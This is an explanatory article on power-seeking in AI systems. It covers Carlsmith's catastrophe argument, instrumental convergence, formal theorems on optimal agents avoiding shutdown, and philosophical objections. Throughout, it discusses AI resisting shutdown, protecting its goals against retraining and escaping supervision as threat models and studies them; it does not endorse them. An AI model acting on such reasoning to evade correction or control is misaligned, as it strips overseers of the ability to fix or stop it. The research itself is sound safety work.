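# Power-seeking in AI systems and how it amplifies other catastrophic risks

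## What power-seeking means and why most goals seem to call for it

In AI research, power-seeking means choosing an action because it gains or keeps power, and power means the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. Money, computing hardware, passwords and influence over people all give an AI system power in this sense, and so does continuing to run. Researchers began to write at length about AI power-seeking in the late 2000s. Their main concern is that power helps with almost anything, so an AI system with an ordinary goal might try to get more of it or resist giving it up. This could happen without ambition or malice, even if nobody designed the system to care about power.

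The worry that AI systems might seek power began as an argument, years before anyone had a system to test it on. The argument depends on a few terms that people use loosely in everyday speech.

### The terms

An agent is a system that chooses actions over many steps to reach a goal. In the report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, gives the example of a person travelling to New York. She books a flight, checks when it leaves and gets up early to pack, and each step makes sense only because of the trip. Carlsmith's definition excludes thermostats and forest fires, because neither uses a model of the world to decide what to do next. It includes the Go-playing program AlphaGo, although AlphaGo models only the board. A system can be an agent in this sense without feelings or consciousness. Carlsmith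 calls a system a planner if treating it as one predicts what it does, and words like "want" imply nothing more.

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with something else. Someone who wants to see her sister married may want a plane ticket, but she stops wanting it if the wedding moves to her own town. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the example of filing a tax return. Hardly anyone files one for its own sake, but people with very different goals do it because not filing would get them into trouble that interferes with most other things they want.

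Carlsmith suggests thinking of power as the options open to an agent. Cash, for example, gives someone more options than a cinema ticket of the same price, because it can buy the ticket, dinner or the bus home. It is therefore worth having even for someone who has not yet decided how to spend the evening. Researchers have since turned similar ideas about power into formal definitions.

An AI system can have delegated power, which people give it on purpose, and acquired power, which it gains without anyone giving it. A company that gives an AI agent an account and a budget to book travel has delegated power to it. If the agent then finds an administrator's password in a stray file and logs in with it, it has acquired more power.

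Misalignment is a difference between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. It need not involve power-seeking. Carlsmith imagines an AI system that runs an electrical grid for two towns and, because of a flaw in its objectives, sends electricity to only one of them during certain storms. People may suffer badly as a result, but the system is not trying to extend or keep its control. It would be seeking power if it hacked into other computers to improve its calculations, or if it resisted the engineers who came to take it off the grid. Not every failure is misalignment. A trading program that loses money because it mispredicts a share price is pursuing the intended objective, but doing it badly.

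### Why very different goals lead to the same means

For most goals that lie at least partly in the future, an agent is more likely to succeed if it is still running, has resources to work with, knows the relevant facts, and faces no interference. So agents whose final goals have nothing in common have reason to want the same few things. This informal argument establishes only that agents have such reasons. An agent may fail to notice them or have stronger reasons not to act on them.

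Each of the four is a kind of power. Continued operation comes first, because a system that has stopped can't achieve anything. Bostrom points out that an agent doesn't have to value its own survival to have a reason to keep running. It only needs a goal that it could still help advance later. But software can run as many copies, so losing one may not matter if another continues to pursue the same goal.

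Resources such as energy, materials, money and computing time are the form of power most easily converted into other forms. Even an agent with a modest goal could have reason to keep acquiring them. Bostrom gives the example of an agent whose final goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Having made them, it could spend further resources on repeatedly checking that there really are 32 and that all meet the specification. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but if the agent gives up nothing to get resources and has nothing better to do, it never has a reason to stop. Bostrom grants that gathering more may not be worthwhile for an agent that has no easy way to expand or that faces rivals of similar strength.

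Information lets an agent reliably bring about more outcomes. The gain can be measured in expected utility, the average value of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a delivery robot must choose between two roads and knows that one is impassable but not which. An on-time parcel is worth 1 and a late one 0. A blind choice has an expected utility of 0.5. With a traffic report, the robot always picks the open road and gets 1, so the report is worth 0.5. If both roads were open, the report would not change the robot's decision and would be worth nothing. Bostrom notes that in standard models the value of information is never negative, since an agent can always ignore what it learns. In practice, though, learning takes time and storage. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests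 part of its own brain.

Freedom from interference is a form of power. If people can halt an agent, take away its tools or rewrite its goals, it can bring about only the outcomes those people allow. This is the form of power that sets an agent against the people in charge of it, because they use the same interventions to correct a system that has gone wrong.

### From chess robots to a general thesis

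Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, once suggested that a program built to solve the Riemann hypothesis might take over the Earth's resources to make itself more computers. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the first systematic statement of the idea in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which appeared in a conference volume in early 2008. He used the word "drives" for tendencies that will be present in advanced AI systems "unless explicitly counteracted".

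*AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a presentation of Omohundro's paper, gets there by a longer argument, which begins with systems that can improve their own software. Such a system has reason to remove its own inconsistencies, because they waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever, burning fuel without ending up better off by their own standards. A theorem from economics shows that an agent free of all such inconsistencies behaves as though it were maximising expected utility. Omohundro derives the drives from this result. The system protects its utility function, the ranking of outcomes that guides it, because a changed ranking would steer it away from what it now values. It also protects itself and gathers resources. In the running example, a robot built to play chess behaves, in Omohundro's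 words, "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". It resists being unplugged, because it could then play no more chess, and it tries to copy itself onto other machines and steal resources.

The weak part of that argument is its middle step, the pressure towards perfect consistency. Bostrom observes that an agent whose beliefs break the rules of probability loses little unless it expects to meet a bookmaker clever enough to exploit them, and that fixing those beliefs takes effort. If that is right, the pressure may be slight for many agents. Bostrom's own version of the argument doesn't need this step, only an agent that is good at finding means to its ends. Bostrom also dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that willpower might resist. His example is the tax return, which people file because they see a reason to, without feeling any urge.

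*The Superintelligent Will* makes two claims. The first, Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. A system far more intelligent than any person might care only about counting the grains of sand on one beach. Greater intelligence therefore does not guarantee good goals.

The second claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, makes advanced AI systems more predictable than the first might suggest. According to Bostrom, an agent that attains certain instrumental values is more likely to achieve its final goal, and this holds for many different goals in many different circumstances. He lists five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, better thinking, better technology, and resources. He infers that these values "are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". The philosopher David Thorstad, in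 *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), separates the claim that these things would help agents from the inference that agents will pursue them, and much of the later dispute concerns the inference.

Computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates self-preservation with a robot that cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead. Nobody programmed the robot to value its existence, but even this small errand gives it a reason to stay on. That reason lasts only until the coffee is delivered, however, and it is weak if nobody was going to stop the robot. Russell and colleagues later showed that a machine will let its user switch it off if it is unsure what the user really wants and assumes the user knows best.

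### Must a rational agent keep its goals?

The second entry on Bostrom's list, keeping one's current goals, should be tested separately because it affects whether people could correct an advanced system by retraining it. The usual reasoning is that if an agent's goal changes, the agent will work for something else and its current goal will suffer. A common illustration is a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. Gandhi refuses it because he wants nobody killed, and after taking it he would probably kill. Omohundro and Bostrom both allow exceptions. For instance, an agent might adopt a new final goal of honouring its agreements, and let others inspect it, so that they will trade with it.

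Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, reject the idea that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) defines such rationality as adopting suitable means to one's ends. Suppose that Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and that she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She does not press it. On the first day she has the goal and is painting. On the second day she leaves the wall unfinished, but she no longer wants it blue. Southan and colleagues argue that at no moment does she fail to take the means to a goal she has. In their view, giving up a goal is not irrational, even if keeping it usually helps one to reach it.

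The best reply came from a critic in the LessWrong discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, where Southan defended the paper. The critic argues that Marian makes her mistake when she decides against the button. She still wants the wall blue then, and she knows it won't be blue unless she goes on wanting it, yet she chooses the course that leaves it unpainted. On this view, keeping the goal is as necessary a means to achieving it as buying the paint. The paper anticipates this objection. It holds that ensuring now that one will lack the paint later is irrational, but ensuring that one will lack the goal is not, because nobody can fail at a goal they no longer have. The critic answers that it is irrational not to take the means, whether or not the later failure still counts as one's own.

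Another participant expressed the disagreement as two scoring rules. Let *s*ₜ be the state of the world at time *t*, *V*₀ the way the agent values states now, and *V*ₜ the way it will value them at time *t*. The first kind of agent picks the action with the highest expected total of *V*₀(*s*ₜ) over all future times. It judges the whole future by its current values, so it will protect *V*₀ wherever a change would lower that total. The second kind maximises the expected total of *V*ₜ(*s*ₜ), judging each moment by the values it will hold then. Given the chance, it would immediately rewrite itself to want something very easy to achieve, so it does not passively accept changes to its goals either.

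Southan replies that the first rule is an extra assumption about the kind of agent involved, while the convergence thesis was supposed to cover any rational agent, however alien. That seems right, and it narrows the thesis. But the agents that matter in practice carry their plans through to the end, and they judge each later step by the aim they started with. The exception for goals is also hard to limit to goals. An unplugged coffee robot has no goals, so by the same reasoning it fails at nothing when it lets someone unplug it, and the argument for self-preservation would fail too. It is more plausible that the robot and the painter both have a reason, when they decide, to avoid what will defeat the aim they have. How strong that reason is and what might outweigh it are separate questions.

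### From power-seeking to catastrophe

Even if most agents have some reason to seek power, it takes several more steps to reach a disaster. Carlsmith's report sets them out as six premises, each of which assumes the ones before it. By 2070:

1. People will be able to build, at a bearable cost, AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks which confer power (science, strategy, engineering, persuasion), that make and carry out plans, and that understand what gaining or losing power would do to those plans.
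2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. Building ones that never seek power in unintended ways, on any input they would meet in use, will be much harder than building ones that do seek it but still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will in fact seek power in unintended ways, and together do more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity, so that people can no longer steer events or correct the systems.
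6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

The arguments for premises 3 and 4 rely on instrumental convergence. Thorstad explains that defenders of premise 4 argue that power is useful for many different goals, while defenders of premise 3 argue that it is hard to find useful goals that power would not help achieve. Anyone who doubts instrumental convergence therefore has reason to doubt both premises.

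The other premises rest on different support. For premise 2, Carlsmith relies mostly on the usefulness of planning, because running a business or a research programme seems to call for a system that can pick actions by their likely results. In 2021 Carlsmith could still describe existing AI systems as lacking either this kind of planning or strategic understanding, and counted that as some evidence that the economy might manage without systems that have both. That evidence has weakened now that AI companies run many agents on work that lasts for days. Carlsmith also considers premise 5 far from automatic. Early incidents could bring recalls, new laws and better methods, unless capabilities rise too fast for people to learn from the failures or competition puts careful developers at a disadvantage. Premise 6 concerns disempowerment that nobody chose, and Carlsmith leaves open that people might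 one day rightly decide to share power with AI systems.

Power-seeking stands out among the ways AI can go wrong because a system that seeks power can resist people's attempts to correct it. Carlsmith contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not try to stop anyone from cleaning. An AI system that seeks no power can do harm only with the power it already has, and it will not fight to keep that power when people step in. This is less reassuring the more power people have already delegated. A flawed system that controls two towns' electricity can do limited damage, but the potential damage grows as people put it in charge of more.

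Each premise's probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true, so the probability that all six hold is the product of the six numbers. Carlsmith gave the first premise about 65% and the catastrophe by 2070 roughly 5%, which implies about 8% for the other five premises combined. Raising all six probabilities from 61% to 68% would double the product from about 5% to 10%, yet few people could defend choosing one of those figures over the other for any single premise. Carlsmith called the estimate "highly-unstable" and subjective, and by May 2022 had raised it to above 10%.

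In November 2025, Carlsmith put the probability that AI destroys the future of the human species in the double digits. The estimate appears in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a post about joining the company that makes the Claude models. The post gives no end date and does not tie the number to the six premises, so we can't tell from it how much Carlsmith's view of that argument has changed since 2022.

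## What is proved about agents that maximise reward

Carlsmith's third and fourth premises depend on the claim that power helps with most goals. Omohundro and Bostrom supported this claim with examples such as the chess robot and the paperclip maker, but a few examples can't show how many goals it covers. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proves that in many simple environments, most of the goals one could give an agent make it optimal to keep options open and avoid shutdown. Critics such as Thorstad accept the mathematics but dispute what it implies about the AI systems people will build.

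### The model

Turner and colleagues work with Markov decision processes, a standard model of an agent that makes a series of choices. Such a process has states, which are the situations the agent can be in, and actions, which move it between them. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state, based only on the current state and action. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and the agent receives that number at every step it spends there. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, the states are the possible screens and the actions are the directions in which the player can move.

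A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state. Comparing policies requires adding up rewards that arrive at different times. The discount rate γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. A reward one step away counts for γ times its size, one two steps away for γ² times, and so on. With γ = 0.5, a reward of 1 that arrives in three steps is worth 0.125 now. With γ = 0.99 it is worth about 0.97, so an agent whose γ is near 1 is patient. An optimal policy has the highest expected total of discounted rewards.

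The reward function represents the agent's final goal. Turner and colleagues keep the states, actions and transition rule fixed, vary the reward function, and look at what the optimal policies have in common.

### Power as a number

They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, an idea they take from philosophy. For an agent in state s,

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V∗(s) − R(s)]

V∗(s) is the optimal value of s, meaning the expected discounted total reward for an agent that starts in s and acts as well as possible from then on. It measures how well the agent can do at one particular goal. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because the agent is already in s and can't affect that reward. E is an average over many reward functions, weighted by a probability distribution that the person using the formula chooses, so a state has high power only if it is a good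 place to be for many goals.

The factor (1 − γ)/γ converts a discounted total into a reward per step, which is the unit of power. An agent that collects a reward of 1 at every future step has a discounted total of γ + γ² + γ³ + …, which equals γ/(1 − γ) and grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Multiplying this total by the factor gives 1. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, power does too.

An older measure, empowerment, does not depend on the agent's goals. In a simple deterministic environment, it is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in n steps. Turner and colleagues object that the choice of n is arbitrary and that the count can miss real differences in control. They describe two environments that have the same empowerment for every n, although the agent can choose its early and late destinations independently in only one of them.

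### A worked example

Suppose an agent must choose between two actions. One puts it in a shutdown state it can never leave. The other takes it into a room with three doors, where it must go through one and stay permanently in the state behind it. Each state's reward is an independent random number, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely.

In shutdown the agent has no choices and collects the same reward at every step, so its power there is the average reward, 1/2. In the room it can choose the largest of three random rewards, which is 3/4 on average, so its power there is 3/4. The discount rate does not affect either value because the scaling factor cancels it.

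For a patient agent, the single step it spends in the room hardly matters, so it compares the four permanent states and heads for the one with the highest reward. Four different rewards can be assigned to four states in 24 orders. Shutdown gets the highest reward in six of them and a state behind one of the doors gets it in the other 18, so the agent chooses the room in three quarters of the orderings. It doesn't need to dislike shutdown to do so. Each of the four states is equally likely to be the best, and the room leads to three of them.

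An impatient agent gives more weight to the reward for the room itself. As the discount factor γ approaches 0, the agent compares only the next state on each side, and the share of cases in which it prefers the room falls towards one half.

With n doors, both figures become n/(n + 1), which is 90% for nine doors and 99% for 99 doors. They agree only because of the distribution chosen here. Another distribution would change the room's power but not the share of orderings, as long as it treats all states alike and never gives two of them the same reward. Each extra option adds less power than the one before. Going from one permanent state to three adds 1/4, while going from nine to eleven adds 1/60.

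Turner and colleagues give a counterexample to the idea that optimal agents seek power by definition. In a small environment, moving north leads to a state with power 3/4, and moving north-east leads to one with power 2/3. The northern state gives access to every worthwhile long-run outcome that the other does, and to more. Yet north-east is the optimal move with probability 2/3, because going north is a detour for most reward functions. A proof is therefore needed to show when keeping options open is also optimal.

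### What "most reward functions" means

The average in the formula depends on the chosen distribution. If that distribution puts all its weight on a goal that rewards only shutdown, shutdown has the highest possible power. To avoid relying on any one distribution, Turner and colleagues take an assignment of rewards to states and consider every permutation, or shuffle, of those rewards among the states. They say that a statement such as "the room is better than shutdown" holds for most reward functions if, for every starting assignment, at least as many shuffles make it true as make the opposite true. Suppose the four permanent states in the worked example have rewards of 10, 5, 2 and 0. A patient agent then chooses shutdown only in the quarter of shuffles that give shutdown the 10.

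Turner and colleagues also define "more options" precisely. The agent's options in a state are the patterns of future visits it can bring about from there, where a pattern records how often the agent will be in each state, with later visits discounted. State A offers at least as many options as state B if there is a way to swap the names of some pairs of states that turns every pattern available from B into one available from A. They then say that A's options contain a copy of B's.

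The first main result in "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" is that states with more options have more power. If one state's options contain a copy of another's, the first state has at least as much power as the second for most reward functions, whatever the discount rate.

The other main result is that keeping options open tends to be optimal. Suppose two actions lead into separate parts of the environment that the agent can't reach any other way, and the options after the first action include a copy of the options after the second. Then the first action is optimal at least as often as the second for most reward functions, again at any discount rate.

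In both proofs, swapping the rewards of the matching states turns any reward function that makes the poorer side strictly better into one that makes the richer side strictly better. Different reward functions stay different after the swap, so those that favour the poorer side can't outnumber those that favour the richer.

The results apply only when the matching is exact, and even the worked example does not meet this condition. Shutdown begins at once, while the agent spends one step in the room before it settles, and no renaming makes those patterns equal. If the agent could also stay in the room for good, one could match shutdown with the room and both results would hold. For cases like the original example, Turner and colleagues prove a further theorem about agents that maximise only their long-run average reward, the limit of perfect patience. Only the states where such agents end up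 affect this average, and the agents tend to end up in the larger of two matching sets.

These agents therefore tend not to stay forever in any given state when others are available. A robot may still cross a spot on the floor without stopping there. But an agent can't leave shutdown, so one that tends not to end up there has to avoid entering it. In Pac-Man, running into a ghost leads to a single game-over screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of other outcomes open. So most reward functions make it optimal to avoid the ghost, even though most of them don't resemble the game's real score.

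### The step to resources

The theorems are about options and shutdown. In their discussion, Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient optimal agents will also accumulate resources, "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". They don't prove this, and they write that they don't yet formally understand whether, when or why agents that seek power in their sense tend to disempower others.

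An earlier model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, described in Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), does include resources. It divides the universe into regions. The agent has preferences about the state of each region, adds up its utility over all of them, and can move resources from one to another. To a first approximation, it loses nothing by draining a region it is indifferent to, and it will drain one it values if the resources bring more utility elsewhere. This is closer to the outcome people fear. But the danger comes from assuming that the agent cares too little about the region where people live, and the argument was meant to establish whether an AI system would have such preferences. Thorstad similarly objects that the model is about how an agent trades off its values and adds little to the case that power is a convergent goal.

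### Agents that fall short of optimal

Hardly any real agent has an optimal policy. Turner and colleagues point out that there is a policy under which a person buys the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say the person has the power to win. They therefore suggest a version of the formula based on the best policy the agent knows.

In one example, going left leads to two outcomes that are easy to find. Going right leads to three, but two of those each require one particular action out of an astronomical number. With rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent that acts at random has a power of 1/2 at the start. Its power rises to 3/4 once it has found the three easy outcomes, and to 5/6 if it knows all five. Learning about the world therefore gives an agent power even if nothing else changes. It also changes which move counts as power-seeking. Going left keeps more options open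 while the agent knows only the easy outcomes, but going right does once it knows all five.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that agents are optimal. Suppose that Pac-Man can end up dead, with a cherry or with an apple, and that these outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death is best in two of the six orders and a fruit is best in four. Turner and Tadepalli noticed that this two-to-one majority holds even for agents that don't always pick the best outcome, as long as shuffling the utilities can redirect the agent from death to a fruit.

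A decision procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if some permutation of its settings turns every choice of the first set into a choice of the second. The settings can be a reward function or anything else that can be permuted. If n different permutations do this and always produce distinct settings, then at least n times as many of the permuted settings lead to the second set as to the first. The condition is easy to meet. Even a procedure that takes a number from 1 to 6 and sends Pac-Man to the ghost only on a 1 is retargetable, though one that sends him to the ghost whatever its settings is not.

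The tendency to survive appears only when changing the settings changes the final outcomes an agent aims for. In the Atari adventure game Montezuma's Revenge, for example, the player has five opening moves. A procedure that takes whichever move has the highest immediate reward will choose something other than "down" for at least four fifths of the shuffled rewards. If every move except "down" were fatal, the character would usually die.

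Turner and Tadepalli use the same game to argue that better training methods are more retargetable. In their example, the reward depends on which items the agent holds at the end. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to get out of the first room, so no choice of item values will make it leave. The first room contains only a key, but an algorithm that can explore three more rooms will also find a sword. It stays in the first room if the key is worth more, and leaves to get the sword if the two values are swapped. Go-Explore, a stronger algorithm, can reach far more of the game's outcomes, so it should be even easier to redirect.

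Turner and Tadepalli speculate that training methods will become more retargetable as they improve, and will eventually tend to produce agents that seek power in the real world. The first prediction is plausible, because a training method's usefulness depends largely on how many different tasks people can apply it to. The second holds only if the tasks developers choose are a fair sample of the possible tasks, which the theorem does not show. Turner and Tadepalli exclude agents whose goals match human interests. They also note that reward shapes a network during training but does not guarantee that the network will pursue reward outside training.

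### What an agent might have learned

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) starts from that gap between the reward and the learned goal. It defines the training-compatible goal set as all the goals for which the agent's behaviour in training would have been optimal. In CoinRun, a simple platform game, the coin was always at the end of the level during training. The agent learned to run to the end, which fits both the goal of getting the coin and the goal of reaching the end of the level. When experimenters put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

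Krakovna and Kramar then place a trained agent in a new situation, where one action shuts it down and the others lead to states it never visited in training. Shuffling the rewards of unvisited states does not change the agent's behaviour in training, so every shuffled goal is still in the set. In their model, the agent receives the shutdown reward only once, because it then stops, but it can return to some of the other states repeatedly. If it is patient enough, its discounted number of visits to one of these states exceeds 1. If a goal in the set makes shutdown optimal, swapping that state's reward with the shutdown reward therefore produces another goal in the set, under which avoiding shutdown is optimal.

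If there are n states of this kind, each goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that favour avoiding it, and no two goals share a counterpart. At least n/(n + 1) of the goals in the set therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown, or 90% if n is nine. This is the same fraction as in the worked example, but it now applies to goals consistent with the agent's training.

The result needs several assumptions, which Krakovna and Kramar list as simplifications they would like others to relax. The agent must have learned a goal, and every goal in the set must be equally likely. There must be finitely many states and actions, and the agent must be patient. No reward may be negative, because an agent that expected only bad outcomes might prefer to be shut down. Finally, the agent must be unable to get from the new situation back to any state it knows from training. This last assumption is strong,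 because real work usually mixes the familiar with the unfamiliar. It is also hard to see why training would make all the goals equally likely. Christian Tarsney argues in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) that results with substantial assumptions about goals or environments give only limited support to a thesis as broad as Bostrom's.

### Avoiding shutdown is not disempowering people

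Thorstad raises three objections to the use of these theorems in arguments for catastrophe. One is that the arguments need agents that will seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently, but the theorems show only that many agents would avoid shutdown. In Thorstad's view, a tendency to avoid shutdown helps to explain why people might fail to stop an agent already trying to disempower them, but gives no reason to think that an agent would try.

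Turner and colleagues' formal definition of power doesn't show that an agent seeking power would disempower people. An agent has more power in their sense when it is better placed to achieve its goals, which might be to save the whales or drink green tea. Keeping options open could even be a reason not to disempower people. Thorstad reports an argument by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow that a world with fewer agents to interact with may offer fewer options.

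Thorstad is right about what Turner and colleagues proved. But resistance to shutdown is dangerous even in an agent with no plans against humanity, because people rely on switching a system off or retraining it to correct its other faults. Turner (2022), a dissertation that covers both sets of theorems, also emphasises this danger and concludes that an agent whose goals conflict with ours "would very probably resist correction".

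Besides shutdown, the theorems cover any irreversible choice where one option offers a copy of every outcome available under the other, plus extra ones. Suppose an agent can stay under supervision, with only the approved outcomes open to it, or escape for good, with counterparts of all those outcomes and others as well. For most reward functions, a patient optimal agent would escape. There is still no proof that escape would lead to disempowerment. How much people would lose depends on facts the model leaves out, such as what the agent does after escaping and whether it needs anything people have.

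### Dreamland

Thorstad's next objection is that if the theorems did describe a real threat, it would be easy to remove. Designers could replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around freely but never leave. Everything it does there is harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of all the agent's options in the outside world, and the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going in. In the worked example, if a Dreamland of 297 states replaced shutdown, a patient agent would enter it under 99% of the reward orderings.

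According to Thorstad, defenders of the theorems then face a dilemma. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, in which case developers have a simple fix. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would see that the dream states are nearly all alike, and value them much as it would value a single shutdown state. Thorstad has some sympathy with this second answer, but it means counting states is a poor guide to what agents do, and the argument that agents would avoid shutdown relied on counting states.

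Turner had already answered a similar worry in the essay *MDPs are not subjective*. Some readers had suggested that a single end state could just as well be described as a million states that look alike to us, which would reverse the theorem's conclusion. Turner replies that the task and the way developers encode the agent's observations and actions determine what the states are, so whether Pac-Man's game-over screen is one state or many is a matter of fact. If there were an enormous number of game-over states, and reward functions could distinguish between them, optimal agents would tend to run into the ghost. By the same reasoning, an agent with rewards scattered at random over all states really would tend to enter Dreamland.

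Even if this is true, it doesn't give developers much of a fix, because they train agents to do jobs in the outside world rather than on rewards scattered at random. An agent whose goal is to deliver parcels gains nothing from dream states without parcels, however many there are. Turner and Tadepalli already account for this in their analysis of Montezuma's Revenge, where the reward attaches to keys, swords, torches and amulets, and the permutations shuffle the values of these items. A million extra screens with no items on them would not attract an agent that gives every item a positive value.

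Counting in this way solves the Dreamland problem, but it loses the generality that made the original theorems striking, because we have to know what kinds of things a trained agent cares about before we can count its options. If it cares about things in the outside world, it has a reason to avoid both Dreamland and shutdown, but Russell's coffee robot had already illustrated much the same point without a theorem.

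### Goals the agent does not have

The last objection is that results about permuted values do not directly show how a particular agent will behave. Suppose that an agent assigns 3 to shutdown and at most 2 to everything else. It will shut itself down. If someone swapped the 3 with the value of a state in another room, the agent would go to that room, but it acts on the values it has. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override of AI systems, accepts this reading and describes the results as "generic tendencies across goal-space, not facts about any fixed agent".

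Thorstad considers connecting the two in the natural way, by saying that the agent could easily have ended up with one of the shuffled goals. A person who sees an old lady waiting to cross the street might value helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those numbers would produce a person who thinks robbery mildly good and helping terrible. Hardly anyone with an ordinary upbringing has values close to these. Adding blackmail and murder to the options produces many more shuffles that favour a crime, but it does little to make the person more likely to commit one. Thorstad expects that an intelligent agent with reasonably good training would likewise have learned that shutting itself down is better than disempowering people.

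In an earlier paper, Thorstad makes the related objection that the theorems leave out designers, who choose rewards with care. A result about all possible rewards therefore shows at most that some care is necessary. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but think it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

Krakovna and Kramar provide the most direct answer, because they count only goals that the agent could have learned from its training. An ordinary upbringing covers robbing old ladies, but their theorem is about situations that training did not cover, where goals that matched throughout training can diverge. In such cases the agent could have learned any of the shuffled goals, and we cannot tell which one from its good behaviour in training.

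This answer shows that the worry is coherent, but the figure of n/(n + 1) still depends on all the candidates being equally likely. CoinRun suggests that they are not, because the agent that missed the coin ran to the end of the level, as it always had, rather than doing something random. Training seems to carry over to new situations in systematic ways, which developers sometimes fail to foresee. The theorems can't show whether an agent is more likely to carry over a general willingness to be switched off, as Thorstad expects, or a general habit of finishing its task whatever gets in the way.

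These results suggest that developers shouldn't expect an agent to accept shutdown if nothing in its training relates to shutdown. Krakovna and Kramar's proof assumes that the agent never encountered the shutdown state during training. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to an agent trained to accept shutdown, and developers have to test whether such an agent will also accept it in new situations.

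## What is proved when only the agent's rationality is known

The theorems about Markov decision processes concern agents that add up discounted rewards, but an agent could instead care only about, for instance, the final outcome. The philosophers J. Dmitri Gallow and Christian Tarsney assume only that the agent maximises expected utility, and examine which of its choices we could predict without knowing what it wants. Gallow concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis is mostly false. Tarsney thinks it contains an important truth that may be of limited use for prediction.

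### Decision trees and random goals

A decision tree branches at each choice and each chance event until it reaches a final outcome. Suppose a courier robot can try a bridge that is open 80% of the time, and can wait or drive round if the bridge is closed. A strategy specifies in advance what the robot will do at every choice. The strategy "try the bridge, and drive round if it is closed" gives an 80% chance of an early parcel and a 20% chance of a late one. Decision theorists call such a list of outcomes and probabilities a lottery.

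The agent's final goal is a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, and the agent follows the strategy with the highest expected utility. Since we don't know the function, Gallow and Tarsney both treat it as a random draw, but they disagree about what "random" should mean.

*Instrumental Divergence* (Gallow, 2024) makes three assumptions about how much the agent values different outcomes. First, the expected value to the agent, given what we know, is the same for every outcome. Second, each outcome is as likely to exceed that expected value by a given amount as to fall short of it by the same amount. Third, learning how much the agent values some outcomes gives us no information about how much it values the rest. An outcome here is a complete history of the world, including what the agent did, because a real agent might care how it gets its results. For example, an agent that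 wants to calculate the digits of π might prefer not to stop calculating to repurpose humanity's atoms.

### Three biases

Under these assumptions, an agent facing a single choice between two acts is equally likely to prefer either, whatever the acts are. Biases appear only when it has more than two options or will have further choices to make.

One bias is towards acts that leave less to chance. To derive it, Gallow also assumes that the values of all outcomes follow the same bell curve. An act's expected utility is an average of the values of its possible outcomes. Averaging over many outcomes tends to give a middling value, while an act with only one possible outcome has that outcome's value, however high or low. Predictable acts are therefore more often the best or the worst available.

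Gallow scores an act's predictability by squaring the probabilities of its outcomes, adding the squares and taking the square root. An act with a guaranteed outcome scores 1, and a coin toss between two outcomes scores about 0.71. The bias towards predictable acts can have only a slight effect on behaviour. An agent choosing between one act with a guaranteed outcome and two coin tosses, each with its own outcomes, picks the guaranteed outcome about 37% of the time, compared with 33% if there were no bias.

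The agent also tends to preserve its desires. Suppose it will soon choose between prizes *a* and *b*, and can first change its desires so that it is sure to choose *a*. Changing them allows only one history, while keeping them lets the agent get whichever of two histories it prefers. If the values of all three histories are independent draws from the same distribution, there is a two-thirds chance that the best one requires the agent to keep its desires. This calculation assumes that the agent judges the future by its present desires, and *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes that rationality requires this.

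Similar reasoning yields a bias towards keeping choices for later. In one of Gallow's examples, the agent can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. With ten prizes, the agent has a 90% chance of waiting on the first day, just as a patient agent prefers a room with nine doors to shutdown. Gallow finds this bias both in agents that commit to a complete plan and in agents that choose by predicting what they will want to do later.

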